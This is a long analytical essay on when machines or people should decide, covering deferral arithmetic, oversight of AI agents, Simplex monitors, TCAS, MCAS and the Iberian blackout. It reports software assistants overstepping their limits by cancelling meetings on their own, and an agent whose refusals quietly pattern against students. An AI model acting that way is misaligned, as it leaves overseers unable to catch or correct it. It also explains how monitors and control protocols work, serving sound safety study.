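Suppose, for illustration, that the machine errs in 2% of cases and a person in 0.5%, that an error costs 1,000,000, and that a review costs 200 and takes 60 seconds. Referring a case to a person then reduces the expected cost of error by 1.5% of 1,000,000, or 15,000.

| Cost of delay per second | Cost of delay plus review | Expected gain | Who should decide |
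|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,200 | 15,000 | The person |
| 1,000 | 60,200 | 15,000 | The machine |

Consulting the person breaks even when delay costs about 247 a second. At 1,000 a second, it would be worthwhile only if the review took less than 14.8 seconds. If the machine's error rate fell to 1%, the gain from consulting the person would be 5,000, and the machine should decide even at 100 a second. So an arrangement that was right when a company installed a system can become wrong as the machine improves, or as people get worse at a task they no longer practise.

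If the person sees the machine's recommendation before deciding, *h* has to be the person's error rate when they can see it. Someone who copies the machine's answer has the machine's error rate, so referring the decision to them adds work without preventing any errors.

### Choosing which cases to refer

An average error rate hides the most useful information, which is where the errors occur. Suppose the machine's 2% error rate reflects errors in 0.5% of easy cases, which make up 95% of the total, and in 30.5% of hard cases, which make up the other 5%. Referring an easy case to a person gains nothing, because the person does no better. If a person errs in only 0.5% of hard cases, referring one gains 300,000, which is more than the 60,000 lost to a minute's delay at 1,000 a second.

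People may well find the same cases hard. If they get a quarter of them wrong, the gain from referral falls to 55,000, which is less than its cost of 60,200. The machine should then keep the case, even though it will probably get many such cases wrong.

Research on "learning to defer" tries to automate this choice. In older systems with a reject option, a classifier passes a case on when its confidence is low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed training a model to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train the classifier and the rule for deferring together, using examples of the expert's decisions. If delay and review carry no penalty (*D* and *R* are zero in the referral rule) and all errors are equally bad, the ideal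 rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right about that case.

These methods usually assume that the expert will answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe dropped that assumption in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after trying software assistants on themselves and their colleagues. The assistants rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask, and acted on its own if the user didn't reply within a fixed time. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division's director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time limit ran out, and a third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

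Their remedy was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who controls the decision and for how long. A software assistant might ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and finally make the decision itself. The software chooses the sequence based on how well each party would decide, how likely the person is to reply by a given time and how quickly the harm from waiting grows.

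In the earlier example, the chance of a reply can change whether the machine should ask. Suppose the delay costs 100 a second, the machine waits 60 seconds before deciding alone, and *p* is the probability that the person answers at the end of that minute. Asking is worthwhile if *p* × (15,000 − 200) exceeds the delay cost of 6,000, which requires *p* to be above about 41%.

Gaining time can matter even more. If a controller could take a temporary measure costing 500 that cut the cost of delay from 1,000 a second to 50, the total cost of asking a person would fall from 60,200 to 3,700, and the person should decide after all. This is a good reason to build systems that can wait safely, since they leave more room for human judgement.

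### What is hard to know

The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are hard to estimate. The machine's error rate is better known for common cases than for new ones, where referral to a person matters most. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a case is unlike its training data, so its confidence is an unreliable trigger for referral.

Human error rates are often harder to find than machine error rates, because few organisations record how often their experts are wrong. After a rare emergency, nobody learns what would have happened if the machine had decided instead of the person, or the person instead of the machine. A grid with one large blackout a decade has too few cases to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 0.5% one.

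An estimate of the harm from an error can hide a value judgement, because someone has to put a number on a death, or on the difference between cutting off a factory and cutting off a housing estate. The rule also relies on averages, and an organisation may reasonably refuse to rely on an average when one of the possible losses would destroy it. It might then require human approval for some irreversible actions regardless of the calculation.

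The rule is probably most useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two engineers who disagree about an approval step may find that they agree on the error rates and differ only on how much harm a minute's delay causes, which they can measure.

### Limits set in advance

When referral takes too long, people can still control a machine through an operating envelope, meaning the conditions and actions within which it may act by itself. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, applies the distinction between ability and authority to AI systems. A system may be good enough to sort cases by urgency and still be unfit to decide them. Howarth wants an envelope to state:

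- the kind of task;
- the context of use;
- what is at stake;
- the range of permitted actions;
- the uses that are explicitly forbidden.

The institution should also record the evidence for allowing those actions and the conditions that would make it reconsider.

Standing rules govern what the machine does inside the envelope. A grid company might let software switch reactors whenever voltage passes a set level but forbid it to disconnect a hospital. Escalation conditions determine when the machine must refer a decision to a person. Howarth suggests checking again whether the case still belongs in the envelope just before any consequential action. Triggers for referral could include high uncertainty, irreversible effects, an impact on someone's rights, an unfamiliar kind of case or an objection from an affected person.

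One failure, which Howarth calls "authority creep", occurs when staff defer to an advisory tool so regularly that its suggestions become the rule, though nobody decided to give it that authority. Another is "boundary drift", in which people keep treating new or riskier cases as if they fitted the original scope. A written envelope gives an auditor something to compare with actual practice, but Howarth's model is conceptual, and no trial has yet shown how much it helps.

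Limits also need enforcement that the machine cannot bypass. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design for company software in which one component proposes an action, another decides whether to authorise it, and a checkpoint verifies the authorisation before anything happens. The design is meant to guarantee that someone or something authorised each action. This guarantee holds only if every route to action has a working checkpoint and the cryptographic keys are safe, and even then an authorised action may be unwise.

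### Anticipatory oversight

AI agents make this kind of control harder because they choose their own intermediate steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every message would save her little work over writing them herself, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she will miss harms until they have happened.

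An agent's individually defensible actions can add up to an indefensible pattern. For example, an agent acting as secretary to the head of a group might decline meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary or short notice. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal would alert her to it.

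#### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that the person who delegates the work, whom they call the principal, should write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, including which has priority when they conflict;
- authorisation boundaries, meaning which actions, tools, data and contacts are allowed;
- considerations, meaning the values, commitments and institutional norms that apply when the specific rules give no answer;
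- escalation triggers, such as high uncertainty, high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour.

The considerations distinguish an agenda from an ordinary list of permissions. They state the principal's distal reasons, which a new human assistant would pick up from colleagues but an agent may not. Many come from the principal's roles as supervisor, colleague or employee. Veluwenkamp worries that reasons shared by everyone cannot identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the agent follows the reasons that bind the particular principal in these roles.

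No agenda can list every exception to its rules in advance. For example, a rule that the secretary may refuse requests from journalists has an exception if the journalist is an old collaborator. The agenda therefore has to contain reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and the principal has to keep revising it.

#### Three phases

The revision goes round in a loop that Baum and colleagues call a spiral, because each turn should improve the agenda:

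1. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda and may test it in simulation.
2. In the runtime phase, the agent acts. Its training should make it respond to the agenda, built-in restrictions limit what it can do whatever its inclinations, and outside safeguards, such as isolated computing environments and tripwires, stop it or call a person.
3. In the inspection phase, the principal reads what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. People whom the agent's actions affect can contribute objections.

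This requires three things of the technology. It must be able to express the agenda as reasons, not just as a list of rules. It must keep records that a person can read, which rules out a million machine-written justifications. And it must let revisions take effect quickly, without retraining the whole system each time.

The loop works better for a secretary than for a power station. The research head can learn from a week of badly chosen refusals, but a grid operator cannot risk blacking out a city to refine an agenda. Where one error could be catastrophic, safety depends much more on simulation and on outside limits that work even if the agenda is wrong. Baum and colleagues accept that current agents may not meet the three demands. They conclude that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively unless they meet these demands, organisations should postpone using them.

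#### How it can fail, and who answers

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures:

| Failure | Example with the software secretary | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal never mentions that students have priority | The principal |
| Translation | She mentions it, but the system cannot turn it into something the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has a usable instruction and does not follow it | The provider |
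| Inspection | Nobody notices the refusals in the records | The principal if she did not look; the provider if the records were unreadable |

Harm can also occur when none of these has gone wrong. For such cases they adopt Maximilian Kiener's idea of "strict moral answerability". Being answerable means owing an explanation to people entitled to demand one, such as the neglected student. It is strict because the duty does not depend on fault. The principal may show that the agent's conduct was justified, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

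The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to avoid what cannot be foreseen. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The principal had no opportunity to stop this particular message, but she did have an opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and she took them whenever she worked on the agenda.

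This reply explains why someone owes the student an account. It closes Matthias's responsibility gap if the gap is the lack of somebody who has to respond. Strict answerability supplies one such party, and often two, since the principal and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the gap is instead the lack of somebody to blame, it remains in cases without fault. Strict answerability also does not determine who pays compensation. The analysis covers only a single principal, so it does not yet extend to fleets of agents under several managers.

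#### The illusion of control

An organisation could write an agenda, hold inspections and file the records without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues consider this the most immediate objection to their proposal. They reply that an agenda made of real reasons looks different from a form filled in for a regulator, that reading whole patterns is different from collecting logs, and that the principal remains answerable either way. They admit that these features make such a pretence easier to identify but do not prevent it.

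Even when an illusion can be identified, someone has to look for it. An organisation could plant a known breach in the records and see whether the inspector finds it, or change one item in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Inspection also takes time and attention that a busy principal may not have, and a conscientious person with too many records to read may produce the same illusion as a cynical one.

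### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two arrangements for reading mammograms. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided which women to call back.

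Gommers and colleagues reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026):

- Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it.
- False alarms were no more common.
- Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that the AI arrangement was not substantially worse.

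Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% reduction in the number of readings.

The software allocated the radiologists' attention but did not clear anyone by itself. This is close to the referral rule, since a second reader is more useful where cancer is more likely. The trial is strong evidence by the standards of this field, because the researchers compared whole arrangements in ordinary screening and followed the women afterwards. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the marks on the images. It also cannot show that low-scoring examinations could safely go without a human reader, because a radiologist looked at every one.

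### Prescribing in Utah

In October 2026, Utah went further with a less dangerous task by letting an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists the acne program as one of three new pilots, alongside pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

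The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes this operating envelope legally binding. The agreement lasts twelve months and covers only the services in the company's approved proposal. All parties must consent in writing to any change to the proposal. The company is responsible for monitoring the system and may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

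In Utah's pilot of AI that issues initial prescriptions, physician review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The first stage protects patients and produces evidence for the second, but that evidence is limited. If the AI made a serious error in 1% of cases, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. If no serious errors were seen in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

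By the 500th patient, a perfect record would lower that limit to about 0.6%. But the later reviews happen after the prescription has gone out, so they can correct an error but not prevent it. Weekly sampling can reveal a gradual decline, though it will miss most individual mistakes. All three stages also depend on the physician spotting errors. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may agree too readily, and neither can account for a symptom the patient left out.

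The number of patients treated shows how much evidence has accumulated, but not how good it is. Moving to the next stage is justified only if reviewers have found few enough errors, so someone must set the limit beforehand. An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That may be tolerable for acne creams, which patients can usually stop using if something goes wrong. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, reviewing 500 cases would be far too few to justify moving on.

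## Automatic protection that acts without waiting for the operator

Some dangers leave no time for human review, unlike a badly chosen acne cream, which does its harm slowly enough that a physician can review the prescription after it has gone out. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fainted over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby ordered a recovery three times over the radio. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a computer then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

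An operator who needs ten seconds to notice, understand and respond to an event cannot control one that is over in five. Designers therefore choose the trigger and the response beforehand, and a device applies their choice when the trigger occurs, even though the most dangerous moments are when people most want a human to decide.

### Reactor trips

The standard example is the reactor trip, the rapid automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In a common type of pressurised-water reactor, four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure quantities such as neutron flux, pressure and coolant flow, and compare them with fixed limits. If a reading passes its limit in two of the four channels, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop under gravity and stop the chain reaction within about three seconds. A power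 failure, the most likely equipment fault, also releases the rods and shuts down the reactor.

The voting rule balances two kinds of error. Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of giving a false signal in a given period, and that channels fail independently.

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a needless shutdown |
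|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two of three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| Two of four | About 4 in a million | About 6 in 10,000 |

With four channels, technicians can also take one out of service for testing and still have a two-of-three vote.

The estimate of 4 missed shutdowns in a million rests on a weak assumption, that the four channels fail independently. If a shared fault disabled all four in just one emergency in a thousand, the chance of a missed shutdown would rise to about 1 in 1,000. A similar failure occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, in the breakers rather than the sensors. The automatic signal arrived, but both breakers stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, using a switch that also worked the breakers through a second mechanism.

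A reactor still needs cooling after it trips, because the fuel produces heat at around 6% of full power just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later. A trip alone therefore does not bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without further action. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, then melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling. A trip gives operators time to respond, much as a trading halt gives traders time on a stock exchange. Some plants are built so that operators need do nothing for the first 30 minutes, but cooling must continue throughout.

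### The Simplex architecture

Dropping the control rods is the right first step in almost any reactor emergency. An aircraft or a mobile robot has no equivalent action, because something must keep steering it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, proposed a design for such systems. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis from Sha's department, describes the design as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

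Sha's introductory example is sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove that it works, whereas a faster program might contain errors. A system can run the faster program, check that its output is complete and in order, and use bubble sort if the check fails or the answer comes too late.

A physical system doesn't allow this kind of check, because a bad command has already moved the aircraft by the time anyone sees the result. The Simplex architecture therefore checks beforehand whether the system could still recover. It has three parts:

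- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network;
- a simple controller, which performs less well but whose behaviour engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which decides at regular intervals which of them is in control.

Run-time assurance is the broader term for designs that check and correct a controller while it operates. That controller can be a person, as in the F-16.

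#### The switching condition

The monitor distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. Admissible states break no safety limit. Recoverable states are those from which the simple controller can keep the system admissible from then on. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

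Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, *x* the present state and *T* the time until the next check. Let Reach(*x*, *T*) be every state that the system could enter before that check with the advanced controller in charge. The advanced controller keeps control only if:

Reach(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the test is whether the system could reach an inadmissible state at any point if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. If it could, the safety controller has to take over immediately. Calculating every reachable state can be slow, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut. Engineers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of the interval to get a margin, shrink the recoverable set by that margin, and have the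 monitor switch to the safety controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the test passes, every state up to the next check is also recoverable. If the test fails, the simple controller takes over while the state is still recoverable, so it can keep the system safe. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the advanced controller, which could be malfunctioning or even issuing commands intended to cause a crash.

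For example, suppose a delivery vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 metres a second, and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed *v* then takes *v*²/10 metres, or 40 metres at the present speed. The monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, by which time the vehicle has travelled 2 metres and reached 20.3 metres a second. Stopping from there takes another 41.2 metres, so the advanced controller may keep control only if the wall is at least 43.2 metres away. If the monitor checked once a second, the minimum distance would be 74.4 metres.

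Handing control back also requires a rule, because switching quickly between two controllers can destabilise a system that either could keep stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum dwell time, which keeps the simple controller active until the system has settled.

#### What it saves and what it costs

Commercial aviation requires evidence that the worst failures will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to show that for a large neural network by testing it. Under run-time assurance, engineers instead verify the monitor and the simple controller, and they don't have to repeat this work each time someone updates the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced controller, which they think run-time assurance should supplement, not replace.

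This protection reduces performance because the monitor sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong. It does so when it underestimates the set of states from which the system can recover, but overestimating that set is dangerous. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to make the estimate less cautious. They calculate in advance the states from which each of a robot's several simple controllers can recover under different conditions. While the robot is running, the monitor assembles the set that fits current conditions and can also switch between the simple controllers.

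Jäger and colleagues tested the design on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first in a simulation of the equations, then in a simulation that included physical effects the equations left out, and finally on hardware. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the design protected the real robot from a controller that had learned to drive by imitation. The monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. The tests cover only one slow robot and one task, but they answer the complaint that such checks take too long for small computers.

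Two other designs aim to avoid abrupt switching. A safety filter makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues value these filters for their smoothness, but Jäger and colleagues report that the filters can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set and wear out the machinery. Blending takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. The average can be worse than either command, as when one controller swerves left around an obstacle, the other swerves right, and the average steers straight at it.

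### How the guarantee fails

The proof covers only a mathematical model of the system, not a system that behaves differently. If a wet road limits the delivery vehicle's braking to 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that passed the test at 43.2 metres can hit the wall at about 9 metres a second, even though the monitor and both controllers worked exactly as designed. A rangefinder that reads ten metres too long would lead to a crash at about 10 metres a second.

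Engineers can design for the worst plausible road conditions. Assuming the weaker braking everywhere would raise the threshold to about 53.5 metres, so on a dry day the simple controller would take over more than ten metres earlier than necessary. The higher threshold would still protect the vehicle only against conditions the engineers anticipated.

Shared equipment is another weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on a computer that freezes, neither can brake.

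Some systems also lack a good fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping immediately can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. The simple controller may have to put the load down before stopping, which is much harder to verify than applying the brakes.

This last problem is acute for AI agents. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses a similar division of labour, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers protecting AI-controlled equipment with non-AI safeguards. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a drug after a possible side effect. A separate "safety oracle" scores the draft and estimates its own uncertainty. The system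 also records how thoroughly people have audited advice of that kind. If the oracle's uncertainty is too high or the advice has not been audited thoroughly enough, the reply goes to a reviewer instead of the patient.

The design only partly resembles Simplex, because the oracle is itself a statistical model and no equations define the states from which a conversation can recover. Withholding the reply is safe only if the patient can wait for it. Malomgré and Simoens show that their software runs in two scenarios, but they do not show that it prevents harm.

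### When the person and the machine disagree

Engineers can give a monitor complete priority over software, but deciding how much priority it should have over a person is harder. Aviation has tried several approaches.

#### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. Between 15 and 35 seconds before that moment, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On most aircraft, the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

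On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen, Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone, with the main telephone lines and part of the ground-based conflict alert out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed that crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

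The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller. The manuals gave conflicting guidance on which to follow, and the Russian crew's described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The controller also did not know what instructions TCAS had given.

Two Japanese airliners nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, the automated collision avoidance system. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to give TCAS clear priority, and the organization did so in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft does not comply.

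The rule applies even though a controller sees more of the traffic and may have the better plan in a particular case. Each crew's TCAS instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs, so letting pilots choose between TCAS and the controller would remove the benefit of coordination.

#### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16 student, flies the recovery manoeuvre itself. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery, rolling level and pulling up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control when the path comes too close to the ground. This is essentially the Simplex condition, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller.

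The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked avoiding new harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore acts only once an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick. The US Air Force introduced it in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

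The override barely weakens the protection here. Pilots who need rescuing have usually fainted, lost their bearings or failed to notice the ground, so few of them try to override the system. Pilots who are flying low on purpose can still do so. The late trigger does more than the override to limit conflict between the pilot and the system, because it makes disagreements rare.

#### MCAS

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX to correct how the aircraft handled at steep angles. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

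On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with the trim switches on the control column. This stopped MCAS, but it started again five seconds after he released the switches. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

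The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches that disconnected the motor moving the tail. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem within seconds and use them. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also set off several warnings. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested using the cut-out switches, and the flight landed safely.

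The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle of attack nears the limit, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

| System | Who carries out the action | What happens if a person disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | The machine | Operators can start a trip but can't easily prevent one | A fault shared by several channels |
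| TCAS | Usually the pilots | TCAS has priority over the controller by international rule | One crew does not comply |
| Auto GCAS | The machine | The pilot can override it from the stick | Errors in the terrain map or position |
| Original MCAS | The machine, repeatedly | The pilots can counter it briefly or cut it out entirely | A single sensor and an uninformed crew |

### The Iberian blackout

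Each of these systems protects one reactor or a few aircraft. A power grid has many thousands of protective devices, and nearly all of them protect something smaller than the grid. When they respond to the same event, the result can be a cascade of failures, as in the blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how each plant lost in the cascade stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

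| Time | What happened | The rule behind it | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 megawatts | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | The plants absorbed about 100 megavars less, and voltage rose |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts | Disconnect if the local voltage is too high | The grid lost another 165 megavars of absorption |
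| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants around Badajoz and in other provinces disconnected about 1,650 megawatts | Overvoltage protection in some cases; the cause of many trips is unclear | Voltage passed 435 kilovolts |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Load shedding cut off customers and pumps | Reduce demand when frequency falls | Voltage rose again |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | Separate two grids that have fallen out of step | France was protected, and Iberia lost its support |
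| Until 12:33:24 | The direct-current link kept sending power to France | Hold the transfer constant | Power left a region that was already short of it |

When the Granada transformer tripped, the main 400-kilovolt grid was at a normal 417.9 kilovolts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the relay was measuring the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. An operator looking at the main grid could therefore see an acceptable voltage while a plant was about to disconnect. According to the trade site Digital Substation, coordination calculations that morning had also rated the system secure against the loss of any single component, but that test does not cover a loss that causes another.

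Almost no margin separated the operating limits from the protection settings. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but Power Magazine notes that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Even if every plant had met its requirements, some could have disconnected at a voltage the grid's rules permitted.

The load shedding is the clearest case of an automatic protection harming the system as a whole. Its rule suited an ordinary shortage of power, but the customers it disconnected had also been absorbing reactive power, and cutting them off left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that this set off further generator trips, which worsened the shortage and made the frequency fall again. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that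 load shedding tends to speed up a collapse when overvoltage is the problem. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review and have an interest in who gets the blame, but on this point its account agrees with Bialek's.

The grid probably could not have been saved by the time load shedding began, because Spain and Portugal were already falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The expert panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have.

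In terms of the tracking condition, many of these devices reflected the reasons of the equipment's owners, such as not burning out a transformer. The separation from France served a wider purpose and kept the rest of Europe connected. Nobody had designed a protection that responded to the voltage of the whole peninsula.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, cite the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so more human control was not an option then. Operators had already performed more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, by EPRI's count, and EPRI thinks that so many can make the system's state harder to track.

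Well-coordinated automation can help prevent a collapse, as it did in Sweden in 2022, when 35 devices for controlling reactive power switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault. France switches about half of its equipment of this kind automatically. EPRI adds that engineers have to size and place the devices carefully, or the automatic switching can cause abnormal voltages.

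Operators could also look for a dangerous combination before it occurs. Albustami and Taha's method takes a possible event, such as losing a plant or switching a line, and calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the next few moments. It predicts which relays would trip next and, where possible, finds the cheapest fast action that would stop them. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid with the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. But those were model grids, and a real operator would need the relay settings, which were often wrong or unavailable in Spain. The method does identify the plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion.

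### When a machine may overrule a person

Speed is a necessary condition for overruling people, but it isn't sufficient. The accidents and successes above suggest several further conditions for a defensible design:

- Independent measurements confirm the danger, and the device withdraws if they disagree.
- The action is limited, and the device does not repeat it on the strength of the same doubtful reading.
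- The action leaves the system in a state that it can hold until people take over.
- Engineers have tested the device together with the others that respond to the same event.
- The people who work with it know that it exists and can tell when it is acting.

Auto GCAS meets most of these conditions. The original MCAS failed nearly all of them, and the load shedding in Spain failed the fourth. A device that fails one condition might still be better than nothing, but its designers have a weaker case for giving it final authority.

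#### The case for leaving an override

The need for an override depends on how often the machine acts by mistake. If the danger is rare, most activations can be false even with a good sensor. For example, if a real danger occurs on one flight in a million and a single sensor gives a false alarm on one in 100,000, ten of every eleven activations are false.

Let *f* be the share of activations that are false, *c* the chance that a person cancels a false one, and *w* the chance that a person wrongly cancels a real one. Let *F* be the harm of letting a false activation run and *D* the harm of cancelling a real one. An override reduces harm if:

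*f* × *c* × *F* > (1 − *f*) × *w* × *D*

Suppose a false activation does as much harm as cancelling a real one, and people cancel half of the false activations and a fifth of the real ones. With one sensor, people correctly cancel about 45% of all activations and wrongly cancel about 2%, so the override is well worth having. If two independent sensors must agree, false alarms fall to one flight in 10 billion. Almost every activation is then real, and the override does far more harm than good.

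That conclusion holds only if the sensors are independent. If one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance error, half of all activations are false and the override is worthwhile again. Engineers rarely know this fraction well, which is probably the best general argument for keeping an override on a new system. The argument is weaker once years of records show that false activations are rare.

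Operators' ability to override automatic systems has both prevented accidents and contributed to them. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the crew used the cut-out switches and saved the flight. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading water-level reading suggested that the system was too full. Operators therefore cut back the pumps' flow, and part of the core melted.

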